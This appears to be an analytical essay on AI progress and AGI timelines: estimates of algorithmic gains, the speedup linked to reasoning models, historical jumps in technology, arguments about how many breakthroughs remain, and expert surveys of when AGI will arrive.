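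The lines fit the measured points closely, but the main worry is still that the LSTMs may not have been trained as well as they could be. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used, but they accept that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

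Other studies give some support for the direction of the result. They report that a 2021 study of speech models also found that loss fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs as computation grew. Another group put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 for budgets around 10¹⁹ operations, well above the 7.9 seen in small models. Neither study tests the lines at budgets as large as those of 2023.

The 88% share is more stable than the total. If all the other changes still multiply to 2.6, the two large ones account for about 85% of a 485-fold gain and 91% of a 35,860-fold gain. Counting improvements that the study left out could lower the share. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated gains of up to 3-fold from better training data and 1.68-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, but consider both too uncertain to include. Including both at full value would raise the total to about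 17,000-fold, much closer to Ho's figure, and reduce the share to 74%.

The transformer probably accounts for more than a fifth of the algorithmic progress in large models, and a few changes plausibly account for most of it. At a small compute budget of 10¹⁶ operations, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better algorithms is perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from ten years of better hardware.

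### What sped up in 2024

Both studies stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, covers the period since. Epoch AI found that the best models improved on this index by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration probably began before reasoning models were released. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, and Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the change ends in August.

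A bend in April is compatible with a jump in September, because the early date may come from the way Epoch AI fitted the data. Its two trend lines had to join, so if scores suddenly jumped, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. A later Epoch AI analysis allowed for a jump and drew separate lines for reasoning models, whose scores rose by 14 points a year, and for other models, whose scores rose by 6. If the line for reasoning models is extended backwards, it meets the other in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

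However, progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then about 11 points in the year to February 2025. The first figure understates that year's progress, because GPT-4 had started so far ahead that other companies spent much of the year catching up. Companies may also have trained some of the later models on text generated by reasoning models. Even so, these scores suggest that reasoning models weren't the only cause of the speedup.

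Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so we cannot cleanly compare reasoning and non-reasoning models after that date. Any later improvement adds to the reasoning trend, whether it came from better data, more spending or a different idea.

The best evidence of cause and effect in Epoch's data comes from two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained network, less than a month later. R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1, a difference of about a year's progress at the slower rate. Epoch estimates that R1 used only about 18% more training computation in total. Since the two models share the same pretraining, the difference must come from R1's reasoning training and the longer working it does before each answer.

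This comparison shows that reasoning training can cause a jump, but not why progress stayed fast afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three things that changed within a few months: companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more computation for each answer. Trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes, or show how much of the continued pace came from the original idea and how much from the money companies then spent on scaling it.

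Epoch AI found the speed-up in three of the four measures it examined: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML, kept rising at the same rate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

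The index's units are also partly a matter of choice. The essay *General capability* compares them to IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A doubling in points per year therefore doesn't mean ability grew twice as fast. Growth in METR's horizons, which are measured in minutes, also sped up by about 40% in late 2024, so the change isn't just a product of Epoch's scale.

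Reasoning models were probably the largest single cause of faster progress in mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That gain is close to Ho's estimate for the transformer and far below Gundlach's. Khoja and Hiscott put the transformer in a higher class than reasoning models, which fits Gundlach's estimate but not Ho's.

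### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Language models are a single, recent case. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress across the history of technology, from pyramids to superconductors. The group measured a jump by extending the earlier trend and calculating how many years ahead of that trend a new development was.

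In their example, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Whether a trend was clear enough was a matter of judgement. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps in the 37 trends they studied (38 by the count in her own summary and on the project's main page):

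- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the SS Great Eastern, in the size of ships
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, which count as two events
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in the altitude a man-made object had reached
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for their weight
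- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987, in the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. This figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound.

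A jump can also happen without a new idea. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be worth building. The Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted a weapon that could shell a city from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit a smaller target.

The transatlantic flight is the most useful example for thinking about AI. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Their flight put the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. The jump happened because aeroplanes could now fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, around the average speed of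 the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if that aircraft could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft improved for the next sixteen years without affecting the record, because none could make the crossing. When their range passed about 1,600 miles, all the speed they had gained in those years showed up in the record at once.

AI systems could pass a threshold like this too. Suppose a job has 50 independent steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it finishes about 60% of the time. Someone who watched only the finished jobs would see what looked like a sudden breakthrough, even if routine work had improved each step a little every month. Most definitions of AGI require many abilities at once, so AGI could also seem to arrive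 suddenly.

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led many researchers to take up deep learning. It was only a few years ahead of the contest's earlier trend, which was very short.

AI may still have had breakthroughs, because a ten-year threshold is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. Ho estimates that the transformer was worth less than two years of algorithmic progress. Even Gundlach's 352-fold gain equals only about eight years at the average rate in their study, and it built up gradually as budgets grew.

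A jump may matter less than the change in the rate of progress that follows it. Grace noticed that the rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. With reasoning models, too, scores seem to have jumped and then risen faster than before.

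### From shares to a count of missing ideas

Even if two changes produced 88% of the algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023, it doesn't follow that one or two more would be enough for AGI. The 88% is a share of past progress, and it would be the same whether AGI needed no further ideas or ten.

Compute-equivalent gains also measure only how much computation a new method saves in reaching results that the old method could reach with more. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is undefined if the old method can't reach a result with any amount of computation. Continual learning, on which GPT-5 had made no progress over GPT-4, may be one such case. A method that gave models lasting memory might hardly change how well they predict the next word of an ordinary text, so it would look like a minor adjustment in studies like these.

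The number of past breakthroughs also depends on what counts as a single breakthrough. Both studies count the transformer as one idea, but it combined attention, which researchers had used in translation since 2014, with methods from 2015 and 2016 for training deep networks. Someone counting in 2013 might have listed three or four missing ideas where we now see one.

Some of the ideas needed for AGI may already be in print. If an idea's benefit grows with computation, tests on small models will understate it, and Gundlach and colleagues say that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. Such ideas would still need a large test, as the transformer did. Slower growth in computing budgets would therefore delay progress in two ways, by making known methods less valuable and new ones harder to recognise.

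The shares of past progress that came from single breakthroughs count against the view that AI can only advance through hundreds of small steps of similar size. Most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested made little difference, but one design change made a very large one. One idea may therefore fix many of the things that models can't do, so fifty failures may not require fifty breakthroughs. But the same evidence doesn't show that a gap with one name, such as continual learning, needs only one idea to close it.

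## The claim that one breakthrough remains

Many people believe that AGI is one breakthrough away, but few have explained why in enough detail to check. Khoja and Hiscott did so in October 2025, partly in reply to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had just said that AGI was around a decade away. They looked at where GPT-5 lost points on a ten-part AGI score that Khoja had helped devise, and judged how large an advance each gap would need. They concluded that continual learning probably needs a standard breakthrough, about as large as the first reasoning models, and that routine research and engineering can close the other gaps.

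### The argument, gap by gap

GPT-5 scored 57% in total, leaving 43 points to gain. The table covers 42 of them. The remaining point is for general knowledge, where models already far surpass any person.

| Ability | Points GPT-5 lost | Reason to expect the gap to close | Size of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | big companies are working on it, with ideas close to existing methods | standard breakthrough |
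| Speed | 7 | known methods make models faster and cheaper every year | routine |
| Working memory | 6 | already at human level for text, and improving for images | routine |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Anthropic's models made things up far less often than GPT-5 | routine |
| Visual processing | 6 | spatial reasoning scores were rising quickly | routine |
| Auditory processing | 4 | a start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | routine |
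| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | models reason well when a puzzle is put into words | routine |

The evidence on reasoning comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzle was described in words than when it was shown as a picture, enough to beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models struggle mostly with seeing, and that better vision would therefore raise the reasoning score as well.

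That is plausible, but whoever writes a description in words does some of the reasoning too, by deciding that the number of corners matters and the thickness of the lines doesn't. Researchers gave the General Problem Solver the same kind of help in the 1950s.

Khoja also estimated a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Since memory storage is worth ten points, a model can't pass 95% without earning more than half of them, however well it does on everything else. The forecast is unusually easy to debate because it specifies an event, a threshold and two dates.

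### Is the list of gaps complete?

If AGI means scoring above 95% on these ten abilities, the list is complete by definition. But a system that met this definition might not be able to do what people expect of AGI, such as holding down a job.

The ten abilities come from research on how people's test scores differ. An ability that almost every adult has would hardly affect those differences, so it could easily be missing from the list, even if machines lacked it. Examples might be remembering what a project is for in its third week, or noticing that an instruction makes no sense and asking about it.

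Reliability is another candidate. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, he would attribute it to poor reliability. The AGI score measures part of reliability, because it penalises models for making things up. But a model can get its facts right and still go wrong partway through a task, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on many half-hour tasks in METR's tests.

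Other people's lists are different. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants longer-term planning and more consistent performance. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he also looks for "true creativity", which includes coming up with the right scientific question as well as answering it. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (early 2025), Steve Newman, one of the programmers behind Google Docs, adds handling messy problems that can't be separated from their surroundings, and "knowledge in the world", which means keeping and revising notes and to-do lists during a complex task.

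Continual learning is on all three lists, which is good evidence that the gap is real. The other items overlap much less. Some may be different names for one problem, since a model that learned from weeks of work might also become better at planning it. Even so, the lists differ too much for all of them to be right about how many things are missing.

Some gaps also can't be listed until earlier ones have closed. In 2015 nobody complained that language models invented court cases, because the models couldn't write a convincing paragraph about one.

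### How routine is the routine work?

Routine work would have to supply about three-quarters of the missing points. Speed and memory retrieval account for 13 of those points, and GPT-5 scored no higher on either than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Judging by the scores alone, these two gaps looked as hard to close as the one in memory storage.

Khoja and Hiscott call them routine based on evidence other than the two scores. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts without internet access, GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models came close to the human rate. If one company can get the rate that low, another probably can too. A low rate is only impressive if the model still answers plenty of questions correctly, since a model that always declines to answer never makes anything up. Still, Artificial Analysis later found that GPT-6 Astra invented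 things much less often than its predecessor, which supports Khoja and Hiscott's view.

The evidence on visual working memory is weaker. MindCube tests whether a model can keep track of a space it has seen from a few angles. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, which is still below the average person. As with the spatial reasoning scores, some of this gain may come from the introduction of reasoning models, which makes it a little odd as evidence that no more breakthroughs are needed.

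Even the six routine gaps may not all close in time. Suppose each has a 90% chance of closing within three years. If they were independent, the chance that all six close would be only 53%. They aren't independent, which helps the argument. If better perception fixed vision, visual memory and visual reasoning together, there would be four separate problems instead of six, and the chance would be 66%. A threshold of 95% also leaves room for a small gap to stay open. But "mostly routine" describes the type of work, and several routine projects can still run late.

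### Where continual learning stands

A released model can learn new things through further training, but this tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. The model's score fell by 89% when the training could change every parameter. It fell by only 11% when the training was limited to a small set of memory slots closely tied to the new facts, and the model learned those facts just as well.

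In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a more ambitious approach, Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the text at hand, while the slow ones change rarely and so protect older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, outperformed standard transformers of similar size at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and was good at finding details in long documents. But the largest version had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the tests didn't measure whether a model can remember for months what a colleague taught it.

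*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, published that December by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, describes a model that keeps training on a text while reading it, storing the gist in its own parameters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested something similar in an August interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote. The model's predictions kept improving with longer texts about as well as an ordinary transformer's did, and it processed very long texts faster. But it had a serious weakness as a form of memory, because it was worse than the transformer at recalling a particular detail buried in the text.

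These results support the view that methods close to existing ones could make progress on the problem, but they don't show that anyone has solved it. In February 2026 Hassabis described current models as "kind of frozen" when companies release them. That April, in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he called continual learning "still unsolved", according to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still listed it among the missing pieces in October. Meanwhile, companies have made models much better at working from saved notes and summaries.

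"Continual learning" may refer to several problems. A system has to store new knowledge without damaging the old, decide what is worth keeping, and learn from feedback that is often late or unclear. Newman distinguishes getting better at selling a product over 500 pitches from working out how to make progress on one hard problem after days of effort. A company that serves millions of customers must also keep one client's secrets out of another's answers, and stop people from teaching its model falsehoods.

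The last two look like difficult engineering problems. One good idea might solve all the others, or each might need its own. Khoja and Hiscott call this the most uncertain of all the gaps and write that one standard breakthrough "may" be enough to close it. In their closing sentence, they drop the "may" and state that AGI is one standard breakthrough and some routine research away.

### Hassabis's count

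Hassabis has estimated several times how many breakthroughs AGI still needs. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of an interview in which he expected AGI in five to ten years, gives his estimate as "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs". In January 2026 he told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of long contexts. His latest estimate, from the April interview, was that there "might be one or 2 things missing", as quoted by The AI Corner. The newsletter ran this under a heading calling the design of AGI "90% solved", but that figure doesn't follow from the quotation.

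If the summary of the Axios interview is accurate, Hassabis disagrees with Khoja and Hiscott more than their similar numbers suggest. Khoja and Hiscott classify an advance as large as the transformer as a paradigm shift, and they think AGI probably won't need one. The claim that "one breakthrough" remains could therefore refer to quite different amounts of work, depending on whether it is attributed to Hassabis or to them.

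He also counts fewer remaining breakthroughs than unsolved problems. In April he named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, and said he thought AGI would require all of them. He must therefore expect one breakthrough to solve more than one of these problems, or routine work to solve some of them. Both are reasonable, but the number of breakthroughs depends on which he expects.

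His predicted dates changed much more than his count of remaining breakthroughs. In February he put AGI five to eight years away, and in April he said about 2030. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October, when he had become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, he expected it within two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes part of this change to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount the urgency a little.

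Hassabis can consistently give an earlier date for AGI without lowering his count of remaining breakthroughs if he thinks people are finding ideas faster, or if he thinks they have nearly found one. But he could also be using "one or two" loosely to mean "not many", in which case we can learn little from it about the state of research.

### A count based on a secret

Another count came from a commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong that urged people who worry about AI to reconsider their outlook in January 2028 if the situation still felt much the same. The commenter, who evaluates language models professionally, had guessed a year earlier that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away. They now counted reasoning models as one of those breakthroughs and thought that about one more might close half the remaining distance.

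The commenter believed in one idea enough to consider spending $20,000 of their own money to test it, though they accepted that they were probably wrong about the details. They wouldn't describe it because they feared that AGI would lead to machines far more intelligent than people, and to people losing control. Another reader objected that nobody could find the flaws in a hidden idea, and that keeping it off a forum would achieve little if large companies were already working on it. That reader asked for at least a date by which the commenter would regard the claim as false.

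The request was fair. The commenter had written down specific predictions and stored them privately. That may keep the commenter honest, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe the claim. They could have named a result and a date, such as a score on a memory test by the end of 2027, without describing the method. They could also have published a digital fingerprint of the full prediction, a short code that would keep the text secret and later prove that it hadn't changed.

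"Half the remaining distance" also doesn't specify how many breakthroughs are needed in total. It would take five to cover 95% of the way if every later breakthrough also closed half of what was then left, but only one if the first made the rest routine.

An older member replied that, for as long as they could remember, people on the forum had been saying AGI was a couple of insights away. Another reader pointed out that someone who said "two" in 2010 and "one" in 2025 might have been right both times, with the transformer as the insight in between. The earlier counts don't prove that the latest is wrong, but they do show that people can feel sure of such a count in very different states of knowledge.

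### Can anyone count missing insights?

In a separate online debate about confident short timelines, one participant denied that anyone can tell whether AGI is two insights away or many. He argued that people often claim to have an idea of what is missing but cannot defend that idea when questioned.

He was especially doubtful of forecasts that AGI will come either within about five years or only much later. Such a forecast makes sense for someone who has one specific method in mind and thinks nothing similar will work if it fails. Otherwise the chance of success should fade gradually rather than collapse in a particular year, because money takes time to reach the right projects and a new insight often leads to further small ones.

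The objection is strong against a bare number but weaker against Khoja and Hiscott, who say which abilities they mean and why they rate each gap as they do. They can still be wrong without knowing it, because their list includes only gaps that someone has thought to test. But a sceptic who can't count the missing insights also has no basis for being sure that there are many.

### From a count to a date

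Even a correct count doesn't give a date without some idea of how often breakthroughs happen. Suppose suitable ones arrive at random, once every two years on average. Over three years, the expected number, *m*, is 1.5. The chance of getting at least one is 1 minus the chance of getting none:

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−*m*) = 1 − 0.22 = 78%

To get the chance of at least two breakthroughs, we also subtract the chance of exactly one, which is *m* × e^(−*m*), or 33%. That leaves 44%. The chance of at least three is 19%. If AGI needs three breakthroughs instead of one, the chance of having them all in three years falls by a factor of four.

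How often breakthroughs come matters just as much, and people disagree about that too. Newman wrote that breakthroughs as big as transformers and reasoning models come only "every few years". Under his post, one reader suggested that the field gets at least one about every five years. Another listed seven in about ten years, including the transformer, the discovery that making models larger works so well, prompting models to reason step by step, and reasoning models. Newman replied that he wouldn't defend his estimate, or even his vague notion of a breakthrough, and hoped somebody would do a more rigorous analysis.

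| Average rate | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 45% | 12% | 2% |
| One every two years | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| Seven in ten years | 88% | 62% | 35% |

This example depends heavily on which breakthroughs count as "suitable". If only one in three helps with the missing abilities, the rate falls from seven in ten years to about one every four years. Methods also take time to go from a paper to a trained model. If that takes a year, the ideas must arrive within two years instead of three, and the probabilities in the middle row fall to 63%, 26% and 8%.

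The example also assumes that breakthroughs come one after another. Suppose instead that two particular ideas are missing and separate teams are looking for them, with an average wait of two years for each. The chance that both arrive within three years is then 78% of 78%, or about 60%, instead of 44%. With many well-funded groups working at once, this assumption may be closer to the truth, as long as the second idea doesn't depend on the first.

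Khoja published no calculation behind his dates, but they fit this sort of model quite well. If one breakthrough is needed, breakthroughs happen on average once every 2.2 years, and turning one into a finished product takes about 1.7 years, the chance of AGI is 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. If two breakthroughs are needed and the other assumptions stay the same, the chances fall to about 15% and 48%.

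### Too sure that many are needed

Newman's post includes the slowest scenario he could argue for without a catastrophe or a deliberate pause. In it, larger models bring smaller gains, and reasoning models keep improving only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Agents mostly disappoint, and getting past their limits requires further breakthroughs on the scale of transformers. AI at most doubles the speed of the researchers looking for those breakthroughs. By 2035 AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some industries, but there is still no AGI, which Newman defines as AI able to replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

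Part of this scenario already looks too pessimistic. In it, models struggle especially with tasks that take people more than a few hours, because nobody knows how to train the strategy and taste those tasks require. Less than two years later, METR's measurements suggested that the best models could succeed half the time at software tasks that take people about a working week. As far as outsiders can tell, companies achieved this mainly by extending methods they already had, though they may have kept an important idea secret.

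Newman seems to have been right that tidy tasks are easier. The gains are still largest where a program can check the answer, and agents still do much worse at work that calls for judgement. But Newman seems to have misjudged how far existing methods would go on tidy tasks.

Even in his fast scenario, AGI would arrive before the end of 2028 only if nearly everything went well. He reasoned that the two years from GPT-4 to o3 had brought one major breakthrough and that AGI needed at least several more, so it should take at least twice that long. His argument depends on counting the missing breakthroughs as much as the optimistic one does.

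Listing research problems and assuming that each needs its own breakthrough can easily produce a high count. A sceptic might list long-term planning, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations, and reliability. If each had an independent 50% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving all six would be under 2%. If a single idea would solve them all, and it had a 50% chance of being found in that time, the chance of solving the same six problems would be 50%.

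There is a precedent for one idea solving many problems. Translation, summarising and answering questions used to be separate research fields with their own methods. Pretraining large transformers on text led to great progress in all of them, and in programming as well. Someone who had expected each field to need its own breakthrough would have greatly overestimated the number required.

A gap can also close without any breakthrough. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like an inability to explore and learn, until OpenAI changed two memory settings. Newman writes that a model's strengths, such as speed and the ability to try a problem a thousand times, might make up for a remaining weakness. Good notes might make up for poor memory in this way. Khoja and Hiscott predict that such workarounds won't keep working over weeks or months. An employer could test this by giving a new employee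 and a model with a notebook the same unfamiliar job for a month.

Until someone has done that, it is sensible to assign probabilities to several possible numbers of remaining breakthroughs. Suppose a person gives a 15% chance that no breakthrough is needed, 35% that one is, 30% that two are, and 20% that three are. If breakthroughs arrive once every two years on average, this person's estimates imply about a 59% chance of having enough within three years. Someone certain that one is needed would say 78%, and someone certain that three are needed would say 19%, even though all three people could agree about every published test result.

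## Expert forecasts and their record

People who work on AI disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In the spring of 2026 one panel of experts gave a median date of 2050. That October, nearly half of the researchers in a smaller poll thought AGI already existed or would appear within two years. Much of the difference comes from what the organisers asked, whom they asked and when.

### The main surveys

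The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they gave their answers some thought.

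The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. To qualify, the system must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

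Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, on that assumption, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their 50% date was 2047. Because the dates are conditional, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. Assuming a straight line between the published dates, the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

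AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in technology, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, and that 10% replied. The respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

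The October 2026 poll is much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five.

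### Same question, different date

AI Impacts also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made of tasks, the forecast date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, but in each round it was decades later.

| When researchers answered | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
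|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 19 years earlier. In the latest round, the forecast date for all occupations was 56 years later than the date for every task, a difference about three times as large as the change since 2016. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Respondents answered questions about particular jobs before the question about all occupations, and perhaps picturing a particular job made them see more obstacles.

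Forecasts also change depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. In 2016 one group gave machines a 50% chance of managing an image-sorting task by about 2020, while the other gave them a 50% chance by 2026. These inconsistencies suggest that many respondents had no settled view and produced a number when asked.

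A survey's date matters most when there is dramatic news about AI. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. The latest answers were collected when reasoning models were only a few months old, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

Who answers can matter as much. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest used AI Impacts' definition of "every task" in a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to meet that definition by 2030, twelve years before the median in AI Impacts' survey. People who read a newsletter about AI progress probably expect more of it than most researchers do. AI Impacts has the opposite problem. It draws its sample from venues where the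 leading companies now publish less, so it probably surveys too few of their staff.

Asking the same people twice avoids this difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked 264 panellists to predict AI's impact by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most panellists hardly changed their forecasts, even though AI systems improved a great deal in that time.

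Surveys on whether AGI needs new ideas are just as sensitive to wording. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a panel report that drew on 475 respondents, mostly academics. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, only 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

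A researcher could say yes to both without contradiction, or could agree with the AAAI majority but deny that AGI needs a breakthrough, because routine improvements might be enough. It is unclear whether "current approaches" included the training behind reasoning models, which was very new at the time. Neither result implies that AGI is far off. About two-thirds of Cybernews's respondents thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, so at least 18% of the sample must have held that view and also said that AGI needed a breakthrough. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

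### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet grade these forecasts of AGI, but many of the same surveys included nearer milestones. The writer Scott Alexander checked 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 respondents had done well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents did badly, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

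AI had already reached some of those milestones before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, yet three years later the median respondent didn't expect machines to play that well until 2027. Respondents expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey.

Alexander suspects that people give the same estimates whatever the year, such as three years for something that sounds easy and fifty for something that sounds hard. If so, the 2016 group may have looked accurate by luck. His figures partly support this. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half the shift expected if people always gave the same number of years.

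Professional forecasters have also underestimated test scores. In 2021 superforecasters expected the best model in June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a set of contest problems for strong school students, but it scored 50%. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress over the same period. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Prieto notes that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI, so those questions are weak evidence of how well people forecast AI progress.

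The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were better at forecasting test results. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Given as the starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
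| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of about 24% for its o3 model around the time of the survey, which makes the forecast for that benchmark less remarkable. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that the forecast would still have been well short with a corrected one.

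The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a much less accurate prediction at the end of 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

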